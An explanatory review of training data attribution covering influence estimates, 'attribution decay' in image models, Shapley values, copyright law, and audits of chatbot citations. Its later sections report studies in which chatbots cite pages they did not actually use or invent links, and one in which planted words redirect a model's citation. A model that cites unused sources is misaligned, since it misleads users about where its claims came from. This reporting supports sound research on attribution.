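Researchers disagree partly because they define success differently. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) want each feature of a generated image to be traced separately. They trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then asked it for a red triangle. A good method should trace the shape to the blue triangles and the colour to the red circles. The training image their method ranked first had the right feature 91 per cent of the time. A similar method might trace the fox picture's style to the painter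 and the fox itself to other artists. But a shared feature shows only resemblance, and researchers would have to retrain the model to show that the chosen pictures affected the output.

### Choosing data and finding the causes of faults

Developers can already use influence estimates to choose training data, where a few wrong scores do little harm. Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on general instructions to improve its summaries of conversations. At each step, their software compared the gradient of each example in the batch with that of a sample summary and dropped the lower-scoring half. Perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty, ended at 5.11 on unseen summaries, compared with 6.31 when the model trained on everything. Each step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89.

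The same approach can help find the causes of a fault. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10 per cent of documents that most influenced toxic outputs reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33 per cent but raised the model's perplexity by 21 per cent.

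The document scores did not separate toxic text from ordinary words that toxic and harmless texts share, or from isolated odd tokens. Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and looked for short stretches with many high-scoring tokens. They then penalised about 2 per cent of the tokens during pretraining, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. Penalising the tokens chosen with the small model also reduced toxicity in models with up to a billion parameters, though these trained on the same text.

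A developer could look for the sources of a social bias in the same way. For the nurse example, f could be log *p*("she") − log *p*("he") after "the nurse said", which is 1.10 for the invented shares of 54 and 18 per cent. The developer would rank documents by how much removing each one should lower f, look for what the top ones have in common, and retrain without them or with less weight given to them. This would test whether the skew comes from, for example, fiction, job advertisements or machine-written text.

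Bias is likely to be harder to trace than toxicity, because a reader can recognise an insult in one document but would find nothing wrong with a single sentence about a female nurse. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a related test on grammar, comparing "the boy hurt himself" with "the boy hurt herself". At most 30 per cent of the top-ranked sentences contained the construction that the model had learned from.

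The effect of removing a group of documents is also not the sum of the effects of removing each one. In the example of 2, 4, 4 and 10, removing one 4 raises the mean by 0.33, but removing both raises it by 1, not 0.67. A developer therefore has to test a group by removing all of it at once. Matlin and colleagues add that such a test does not prove the developer's explanation for a bias, since removing job advertisements might reduce the bias for a different reason. They also warn that knowing which data lead to which behaviour could help an attacker decide what to plant in the training data.

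When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from part of a model's training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of text at random. This finding is about a kind of text, and it holds even if many of the individual scores are wrong. An author who wants credit for an output, however, needs the score for a specific work to be right. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified sources could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. Better estimates would reduce those errors, but the influence of a single work may become very small as the training set grows.

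## Why a single source's influence can vanish

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) call this decline "attribution decay". They ran leave-one-out tests on image models for every source in the training data and repeated them with training sets of different sizes. With enough data, they could often remove any one picture, or everything by any one artist, and still get almost the same output.

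For each generated picture, they made a full set of alternatives, one for each source left out, always with the same starting noise. Their measure of how much a single source mattered is the counterfactual radius:

radius = the largest value of d(y, yᵢ) over all sources i

Here y is the generated picture, yᵢ is the picture the model makes without source i, and d is the distance between them. If removing each of three sources in turn gives pictures at distances of 2, 3 and 11 from y, the radius is 11, the largest of the three. A small radius means that removing any single source would not have changed the picture much. It doesn't show what would happen if several sources were removed at once.

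### Removing a source without retraining

To avoid retraining a model for every source, Dai and Gifford built each image generator as an ensemble of smaller models trained separately on overlapping parts of the data. The generator makes a picture by averaging the smaller models' estimates of the noise. To remove a source, it switches off every smaller model trained on that source and averages the rest.

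This must not remove any other source by accident. With four components, A to D, the method works for six pictures:

| Picture | Components trained on it | Components left after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D |
| 2 | A, C | B, D |
| 3 | A, D | B, C |
| 4 | B, C | A, D |
| 5 | B, D | A, C |
| 6 | C, D | A, B |

Suppose the program removes picture 1 by switching off A and B. Component C trained on pictures 2, 4 and 6, and D on pictures 3, 5 and 6. Together they learned from all five other pictures but not from picture 1. This works for any of the six because no two pictures share the same pair of components.

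The number of pictures an ensemble can handle grows very quickly with the number of components. If each picture goes to half of n components, there are n! / ((n/2)!)² combinations, which is 6 for four components and 705,432 for 22. Most of the ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had 22 components. By the same arithmetic, 33 would be enough for a billion pictures.

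The removal erases everything learned from the picture, but it also halves the number of components and changes the weight of the other pictures. After picture 1 is removed, both remaining components were trained on picture 6, but each of the other pictures was used to train only one. These side effects probably enlarge the radius, so they are unlikely to explain why it shrinks. A more serious worry is that averaging many components might dilute the effect of any one picture, which would make ensembles a poor guide to ordinary models.

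To check this, Dai and Gifford trained ordinary models from scratch on 256 images of handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time, and did the same with 1,024 images. They trained 1,282 models in all, including one on each complete set. The radius again fell as the training set grew, which shows that ensembles did not create the effect, but the check covers only small sets of very simple images.

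### How quickly the radius shrinks

The main experiment used 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. The images came from seven public collections of digits, clothing, everyday objects, celebrity faces and art. For each ensemble, the team averaged the radius over 25 to 100 generated pictures and fitted a power law to the results:

average radius = a × n⁻ᵇ

Here n is the number of training images, and a and b are constants. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in data divides the radius by the same factor, which would be about 2 if b were 0.3.

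The team measured distance by comparing both pixels and content. Pixel distance can be misleading, since moving a fox slightly to the left changes many pixels but hardly changes the picture. To compare content, the team used OpenCLIP, a model that converts a picture into numbers representing what it shows. The fitted curve accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles in pixel distance (R² = 0.85) and 59% in content distance (R² = 0.59). The kind of picture may explain some of the remaining variation in content, since tests on digits and clothing showed different rates of decay.

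Removing one picture from a larger collection might matter less simply because the picture is a smaller share of the data. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. Each removal took out about 1 per cent of the data, or roughly three images from the smallest training set and 85 from the largest. The radius still fell as the training set grew. It also fell when they trained models for the same number of passes through the data, and when they used two other measures of distance.

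In six of the ensembles, a source was every photograph of one person, and in two it was every work by one artist. In both cases, the radius was smaller with more data. The evidence on artists is weaker because it compares a model trained on 1,336 faces from works of art with one trained on 50,000 works from a different collection.

Neither artist test resembles the request for a fox in a named painter's style. Dai and Gifford tested text prompts on celebrity faces, but did not test how removing an artist's work affects images prompted with that artist's name. If the painter's name occurs only in the captions of her own 300 pictures, a model trained without them could not connect her name with a style, and the fox would probably change. The fox might stay the same if imitators' pictures are also captioned with her name.

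A radius of exactly zero is rare. Dai and Gifford looked for one in a model that draws digits using only black and white pixels, so two outputs can easily be identical. Of 3,731 digits, 14 stayed identical whichever source they removed. The "often" in their title therefore refers to pictures that hardly change, and how much change is acceptable depends on the purpose. A company checking for copied photographs might ignore a slightly different cloud that might matter to a scientist studying the model.

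### When the closest match is not the cause

Someone who wants to trace a picture without retraining a model might simply look for the most similar training picture. Dai and Gifford tested this by finding the closest match, removing its source and generating the picture again. If the new picture still had the same closest match, the output had not depended on that source, and they counted the match as false. Because removing an unrelated source can also change the closest match, they corrected for chance:

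false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is how often the match stays the same when its own source is removed, and p₂ is how often it stays the same when a random other source is removed. If p₁ were 72 per cent and p₂ were 90 per cent, the rate would be 80 per cent.

In a model trained on 1,336 works, the closest match to one generated picture was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's work from the training set changed the output considerably. In a model trained on 50,000 works, the closest match to another picture was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but removing everything by Jones left the output largely unchanged.

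The test used the closest match to every generated picture, even when the match was not very close. A photographer who finds a near-duplicate of a distinctive photograph has much better evidence, as does a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot reproduces. Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than 20 years, therefore goes too far when he concludes in Kaptur that creators should stop building legal cases on resemblance.

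### Two copies of the same photograph

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing a source leaves the output unchanged, the source did not affect it. If the same is true of every source, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

The first step fails when one source can replace another. Suppose the training data contains two identical copies of a photograph of a lighthouse in a storm, one from the photographer's website and one from a newspaper's. The model needs at least one copy to draw the scene, and either is enough. The value is 1 if the model can draw the scene and 0 if it can't.

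| Copies in the training data | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| The photographer's only | 1 |
| The newspaper's only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Removing either copy alone leaves the value at 1, so the leave-one-out test gives each copy an influence of zero. But removing both lowers the value to 0, and the model clearly learned the scene from the photograph. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is a well-known problem for definitions, like Dai and Gifford's, that count something as a cause only if the result would have been different without it.

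Duplicate images also affect the false attribution rate. Suppose the training data contains two copies of a picture of a lighthouse, and the model draws that lighthouse. The test would count a match with either copy as false, because removing just that copy would leave the output the same. The model may still have learned from an image that the test counts as a false match.

Dai and Gifford suspect that this kind of redundancy causes attribution decay. They suggest that large collections repeat the same useful features across many pictures, so the model can learn them even if any one picture is missing. They haven't tested this. If they are right, removing duplicates from the training data might make outputs easier to attribute, although developers usually do it to reduce memorisation.

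### Dividing the influence

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, handles duplicates differently. *Data Shapley* (2019) applies it to training data. Imagine adding the sources one at a time and recording how much each increases the value when it arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average increase over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier sources and i) − v(earlier sources)]

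Here v is the value of a set of sources. The two lighthouse photographs can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Added by the photographer's copy | Added by the newspaper's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's first | 1 | 0 |
| Newspaper's first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

If either of two identical copies is enough, the Shapley value gives each copy half of the total. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the general case. If any one of m interchangeable examples is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/m of the total, while the leave-one-out test gives each zero when m is at least 2.

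If any one of the 1,000 pages would have taught the model the fact about the Alder Bridge, the Shapley value gives each page a thousandth of the credit for the sentence. This result is consistent with Dai and Gifford's claim that no single page matters much. But the thousand shares add up to one, not zero, so a company could not use the Shapley value to argue that it owes nothing to its sources as a group.

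The Shapley value also doesn't settle who deserves credit, because the journalist who uncovered the closure gets the same thousandth as a blogger who repeated it. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) includes a proof that if someone duplicates an entire dataset, the duplicate takes half of the original's value.

The calculation also needs the value of every combination of sources. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, tried it with Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the largest share went to the artist whose style a picture most resembled. Four artists have 16 combinations and 20 have about a million. For the 2,108 artists in Dai and Gifford's largest art collection, the number of combinations has 635 digits. Approximations reduce the computation, but the researchers expect their method to work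 best with a handful of owners. They warn that very small sources would get tiny shares, which might mostly reflect randomness in training.

### How far the result reaches

Some commercial image models have trained on about a billion images, roughly 6,100 times as many as Dai and Gifford used for their largest ensemble. The training sets in their study varied in size by a factor of only about 640, so applying the result to commercial models means extrapolating over a wider range than they measured. In 2024, Dai and Gifford calculated that with 100 million images the average change would be too small to see. The steady decline they measured makes this plausible, but nobody has tested it at that scale. The method also cannot work on an existing product unless its developer built it as an ensemble.

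A source's influence may also still exist but be too small to detect in a single training run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes leave-one-out tests on a small network trained on data about concrete. Removing one example shifted the result slightly, but the shift was visible only when averaged over a great many training runs.

Dai and Gifford did not remove several artists together, and they accept that their results do not rule out attribution to larger groups. Other researchers are working on group attribution. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a way to find a set of influential pictures, checked by retraining the model from scratch, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to predict how an output would change if a group of pictures were added or removed. Such a method might show that the fox's style depends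 on the painter and her imitators together, even if no one artist's work was necessary.

It is not yet known whether attribution decays in language models, according to MIT. Dai and Gifford expect that it does, because redundancy comes from the data, not the type of model. Attribution could decay for facts repeated across many sources, as in the example of the thousand pages about the bridge, but a passage that occurs in only one book has no other source to replace it.

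An average can hide exceptions. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which models trained on about a billion images still produced near-copies of training pictures, about once in every million outputs. At that rate, a service that made 10 million pictures a day would produce about ten near-copies daily.

Press coverage has sometimes ignored these exceptions. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* says that removing an artist's work from the training data would not change an output, even one that looks exactly like that work. This cannot be true of a near-copy if the picture appears nowhere else in the training data. Melcher makes a similar objection to coverage that used the *Mona Lisa* as an example. He writes that the test removes one file, but any large collection contains many other reproductions and descriptions of the painting.

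### What follows for responsibility

In US copyright law, a claimant has to show that the defendant had access to the original, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it, and that the defendant's work is substantially similar. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", at least for companies that collect enough data. Dai told the artist and columnist Sarp Kerem Yavuz that this would be ironic if training itself counts as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is" (Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*). He also suggested that a company could show in court that removing a claimant's image leaves the output unchanged.

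Such a demonstration would not show that the company lacked access to the image, which it had downloaded. It might not even show that the model could do without the work. Yavuz asked whether a model trained without any of David Hockney's pictures could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called the question speculative but said that such a model could, if traces of the painting remained in the training data. Those traces might include parodies, and a model that learned the composition from one would still have learned it indirectly from Hockney.

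*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) uses a stricter test. To create a model without access to a work, a developer would have to remove the work and everything that stems from it, including parodies and other derivative works. Cohen, a computer scientist, also quotes an objection by Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann to an earlier proposal based on similar reasoning. They point out that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. So the newspaper's copy of the lighthouse photograph does not excuse a company that used the photographer's copy.

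The earlier proposal, near access-freeness, compares a model with a "safe" one that had no access to the work:

P(model copies the work) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(safe model copies the work)

With k = 1, for example, access can at most double the chance of copying in response to any one prompt. Cohen proves that a model can meet this condition and still let a user reconstruct its training data word for word, because each answer can reveal a little and the user can ask many times. The counterfactual radius is also measured one output at a time, so a low radius for each picture would not rule out the same problem.

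David Gifford thinks the findings raise questions about fair use, whether outputs can have their own copyright, and how authors get paid. He told MIT that companies that want to claim their outputs are not derived from individual works should change their models so that they can prove it. A company could measure the radius of each picture and generate a new one whenever the radius was too large.

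Melcher objects that this would treat an untraceable model as a compliance achievement and reward companies for collecting more data. The filter would catch a near-copy of a photograph that occurs once in the training data, but it could pass a near-copy of the lighthouse, because the second photograph keeps the radius small. To prevent this, the company would first have to group all copies and adaptations of a work into one source, which is very hard for a billion pictures.

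Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution would show whether an output resembles a protected work because of copying or coincidence. But he said the study gives reason to think that attribution will fail for the models people care about, in which case courts and technologists would need other ways to assess copying. On this view, a small radius makes this particular test inconclusive and does not clear the company.

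Legal claims about training do not depend on tracing an output to its source. Yavuz points out that a company could still be liable for how it trained its model. Dai accepts that the argument based on removing one artist's work at a time fails if every artist objects together, because the model would not exist without any art.

Melcher instead recommends the economic argument that generated pictures flood the market and drive down licence fees. Two US judges disagreed about this argument in June 2025. Judge Alsup rejected it in a case against Anthropic, reasoning that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Two days later, in a case brought by Richard Kadrey and other writers against Meta, Judge Chhabria wrote that market harm would often decide such disputes, but he ruled for Meta because the writers had not made the argument or gathered evidence for it.

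Melcher also wants companies, before training starts, to list the files they will use and keep signed records of what they licensed, because he believes no tool can recover this information from a finished model. His view is more pessimistic than the study warrants, since the study did not test large groups of sources. Still, a list of files can show whether the company used the lighthouse photograph, which the counterfactual radius cannot.

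## Citations in generated answers

Many chatbots fetch documents while they answer and link to them, so users get some sources even when the developer keeps its training data secret.

### How a link gets into an answer

Suppose a user asks when the Alder Bridge closed, and the product's search returns five web pages. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude handles such pages. Software splits them into short passages and gives each an ID. The model receives the passages with the question and, as it answers, adds the IDs of those that support its claims. The software then turns the IDs into links.

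Claude's Citations feature copies quotations from the stored passages, so they are always exact. Pleias-RAG, a family of small open models, generates the quotation along with the answer, so the wording may differ from the source. Other systems find and link to matching pages only after the model has finished its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that links added this way cannot reflect how the model produced the answer.

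Attribution is easier when a model answers from, say, five retrieved pages than when the source could be any of billions of training documents. A leave-one-out test removes one page and repeats the request, without retraining the model. Testing hundreds of short passages this way takes hundreds of requests, so a method called ContextCite removes random sets of passages and estimates each passage's effect from the results.

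All this applies only to the retrieved part of an answer. If the chatbot adds that cracked cables were common in bridges of that age, and none of the five pages mentions this, the record of fetched pages can't show where the claim came from. Even if one of the pages mentions it, the model may have learned it in training rather than taken it from the page.

### When the model already knew the answer

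A citation can mean that a page supports a claim or that the model got the claim from that page. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the claim also depended on the page.

In the bridge example, the model learned the closing year from 1,000 training pages and would answer "1987" without any search results. This time the software also fetches the inspector's report, which gives the same year, and the model writes that the bridge closed in 1987 and links to the report. The link is correct, but a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model took the year from the report or produced it from training and then picked a page that matched.

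A tester can separate the two cases by changing the year in the report to 1991 and asking again:

| New answer | Where the year came from | What this suggests about the original link |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, with a link to the report | The report | It supported the claim and was its source |
| 1987, with a link to the report | Training | It supported the claim but was not its source |

Someone who only wants to check the date can use the link whether the model took the date from the report or from memory. The difference matters if the inspector later corrects the report, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old year while linking to the corrected page. It also matters for credit, and for any scheme that pays sites when a chatbot cites them. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be so complex that users struggle to check whether they support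 the answer.

### Changing the facts in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked 800 questions and supplied five retrieved passages with each. When a number, such as a year, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked again.

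The share of answers that kept the original number ranged from 1.2 per cent for the smallest model to 15.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of these remembered answers still carried a citation, about the same as for answers taken from the passages.

The rate also depended on how far the false date was from the true one:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
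|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may use a passage when the date is plausible but rely on its training data when the date is absurd, so the smallest change probably gives the best estimate for ordinary use. The 14-billion-parameter model often detected the altered text. In about a quarter of cases, its answer included the false number, the number from its training data and a warning that the source seemed wrong.

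Firms usually check citations with a separate model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. In this experiment, such checks were no better than chance at telling remembered answers from the others. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't explain the test result, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered numbers. A checker that compared numbers carefully would have caught the mismatch.

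Removing passages also worked poorly, although *ProvenAI* (2026) uses this approach to measure a document's influence. If two passages give the same date, removing either one changes little, as with the two lighthouse photographs. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages. Even so, at most 45 per cent of the claims that the team's detector flagged as coming from memory actually did. The detector mainly measured what the model had memorised, but a model can copy a date from a passage even when it has memorised that date. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number without the passages for 220 claims, but it gave the altered number for 191 of them when shown altered passages.

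In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model can be led to cite the wrong source. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

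Planting matching words in a page moved the citation for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. These figures measure how often a citation follows matching words, which is not quite the same as how often citations to unaltered pages are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues had reported rates of up to 57 per cent with a similar method, but did not measure how often the model would have cited the altered page anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added that comparison. They also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers, and found no improvement in citations, in a test large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

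### Finding the same words in the training data

When a model answers without retrieving pages, a developer can search its training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

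It relies on an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow each one, so all occurrences of "closed in 1987" are next to each other in the index. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons.

For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest stretch of text that also appears word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long ones with rare words. It then shows up to ten documents for each stretch, ranked by how well they match the whole conversation.

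A match proves that the training data contained those words, but not that the model learned them from the document shown. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", the tool found the phrase in fan fiction about hobbits, but the model could have learned it from any page that contains it. A match also doesn't show that a claim is true, since the matching page may contain the same mistake. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as citations for it.

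The lack of a match proves even less, because the model may have reworded what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the matching text, and OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens.

### Tracing invented facts

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests whether other methods can find a source when the wording has changed. The Microsoft researchers used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They trained nine open models, each with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and on rewritten versions. As in the tests by Yu and colleagues, the models could not have learned these facts anywhere else.

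The team asked five short questions about each article and kept the questions out of the training text. For every answer, a search method had to rank documents by how likely they were to have supplied the fact. The collection also contained decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. A decoy for the Alder Bridge might describe the bridge but leave out when it closed.

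The researchers compared 11 existing text-search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal representations of each document. They trained ScoringModel on answers paired with their true sources and tested it on articles not used in that training. The table gives the percentage of answers for which a correct document appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

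| Type of question | Best existing search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced by a code | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel did best on every type of question, even though the team compared it with the strongest existing method for each model and question type. But with indirect questions, it missed the source more than four times out of five. A success means only that one of ten documents is right, so a person still has to read them.

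The task was easier than tracing a commercial model's answer because the collection was tiny compared with the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches, and because the researchers knew the true sources, which they needed to train ScoringModel. A developer has no list of true sources for ordinary facts, many of which come from hundreds of pages. Li and colleagues describe their methods as an aid for human auditors and warn that a high rank does not prove a document caused the output.

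### Audits of chatbots

Audits of finished products mostly check whether a link works, leads to the right page and supports the claim. They do not test whether the model used the page, so a chatbot could pass even if it generated every answer from its training data alone.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools. The team took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. It chose only excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. According to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in the Columbia Journalism Review, the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3.

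Some tools invented web addresses, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers cited links that led to error pages. Other tools linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News, which deprived the original publisher of credit and visitors. Licensing deals did not guarantee better results. The owner of the *San Francisco Chronicle* has a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper. The team ran each query once, and few users ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so the error rate does not describe everyday use.

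*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 ordinary news questions to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and included missing links, unsupported claims and false statements about where information came from.

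| Assistant | Answers with significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure, and the combined rate for the other three is about 18 per cent. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers, and in others it named one broadcaster but linked to another. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT tested Perplexity, an answer about the Gulf of Mexico listed nine links but referred to only three of them. The other six included an article about a mumps outbreak. Finland's Yle called such unused links "ceremonial citations".

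The study's design may have caused some of these errors. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. The journalists also worked for organisations with an interest in the result, including CBC/Radio-Canada, which is among the media companies suing OpenAI. Even so, the share of answers that the BBC rated as having a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 per cent in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37 per cent in this one.

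The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But in July 2026 the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. Those figures predate the current models, so the assistants may have improved since.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. The questions and scoring differ from the EBU's, so the results cannot show whether sourcing has improved since 2025.

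Creative Commons also cites a study led by the AI Disclosures Project, in which more than 30 per cent of answers from leading models with web search gave no sources. The researchers blame design choices as well as technical limits, since the best systems already do much better. Their explanation is persuasive for missing and broken links, because software can check for both before the user sees the answer. It is less persuasive for links to pages the model didn't use, which even the best detector that Abbas and colleagues tested could not reliably identify.

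## Credit, payment and disclosure of training data

Chatbots sometimes cite pages the model never used, so a scheme that pays a website for each citation would send some of the money to the wrong pages. Other schemes pay for permission to train on a work, or for the work's estimated influence on an output. The law seldom requires developers to give credit. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) examined 40 laws, rulings and policy documents issued between 2019 and 2026, mainly from the EU and the US, and found that none created a general duty to acknowledge authors whose works a developer uses for training.

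### What each way of paying has to measure

| Way of paying | What the payer has to know |
|---|---|
| Flat licence: one fee for permission to train on a collection | Who owns the rights in the collection |
| Settlement per work: the same sum for every work copied | Which works the developer copied, and who owns each one |
| Shared pool: many owners divide a fund by an agreed measure | Who belongs to the pool, and each member's score on the measure |
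| Payment per retrieval: a fee whenever the product fetches a page | Which pages the software fetched, and who owns them |
| Royalty per output: a share of the income from each output | How much each training work influenced that output |

A flat licence needs little information because the buyer and seller only have to agree on a price, but the seller earns nothing extra if the product becomes popular. Payment per retrieval is also practical, since the software can record what it fetches. The buyer still has to decide whether to pay for every page fetched or only for those the answer refers to. The Perplexity answer about the Gulf of Mexico listed nine links and referred to three, so an equal fee for every link would have sent two thirds of the money to the other six. Retrieval fees also pay nothing for the use of a work in training.

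The choice of rule can change who gets most of the money. Suppose a music service has $1,000 to divide among three musicians whose tracks it used for training (all figures invented):

| Musician | Tracks used | Same sum per track | Estimated influence on the songs sold | Royalty by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | $600 | 20% | $200 |
| Ben | 30 | $300 | 30% | $300 |
| Cleo | 10 | $100 | 50% | $500 |

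Cleo might have so much influence because users often ask for a style that only she plays. She earns five times as much under the royalty, while Ana loses two thirds of her income. Ana could reply that the service chose to copy 60 of her tracks and should pay for all of them. Paying per track needs only a list of files, whereas the royalty depends on an estimate of influence, and Schoenegger and Roth found that different types of estimation method often disagree. If another method put Cleo's influence at 25 per cent, she would lose $250.

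### A royalty for generated music

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a royalty for each piece of music a model generates. The proposal is based on YouTube's Content ID, which detects copyrighted music in uploaded videos and gives the owner a share of the revenue. Owners who can choose between having a video removed and earning money from it mostly choose the money. Deng and colleagues prefer royalties to filters that stop a model from copying, because filters can protect songs without paying anyone for them.

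Their proposal would assign each generated song's income to the training tracks that influenced it. They define a track's influence as the effect of leaving it out and retraining the model. The team estimates this effect from gradients and reports a reasonably high correlation between the estimates and results from retraining.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether similarity could replace influence, since it is easier to judge and courts already consider it. The most influential tracks did tend to resemble the output, but across all tracks the two measures agreed poorly. The researchers conclude that similarity is a bad basis for royalties. That follows if royalties are meant to pay for a track's contribution to the model. Someone who wants to compensate musicians for lost sales might still prefer similarity, because a generated song is more likely to replace one it resembles.

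Even with perfect influence estimates, firms would still have to choose a payment rule. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each, and one generates 90 songs that draw only on Ana's work while the other generates 10 that draw only on Ben's. Spotify's rule, called pro rata, puts all the money in one pool and divides it by use, so Ana would get $18 and Ben $2. SoundCloud's user-centric rule divides each subscriber's fee separately, so each musician would get $10. Deng and colleagues found in simulations that the payment mechanism greatly affects how unequal musicians' incomes are.

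Sony's research shows that such a royalty is far from commercial use. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into* (2026) describes a method that Sony AI, the group's research arm, developed for a model trained on 115,000 tracks. Like the method of Berdoz and colleagues, it works backwards from the output. It makes the model "forget" a generated track and then scores every training track again.

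Tracing one generated track took about five hours on eight high-end GPUs, or about $250 at cloud prices. That is more than two years of payments from a subscriber paying $10 a month. The method scores every training track, so the cost should rise roughly in proportion to the number of tracks, reaching nearly $22,000 per song with 10 million tracks. A service could spend much less by tracing a random sample of its songs, but this would give poor estimates for musicians who influence few songs.

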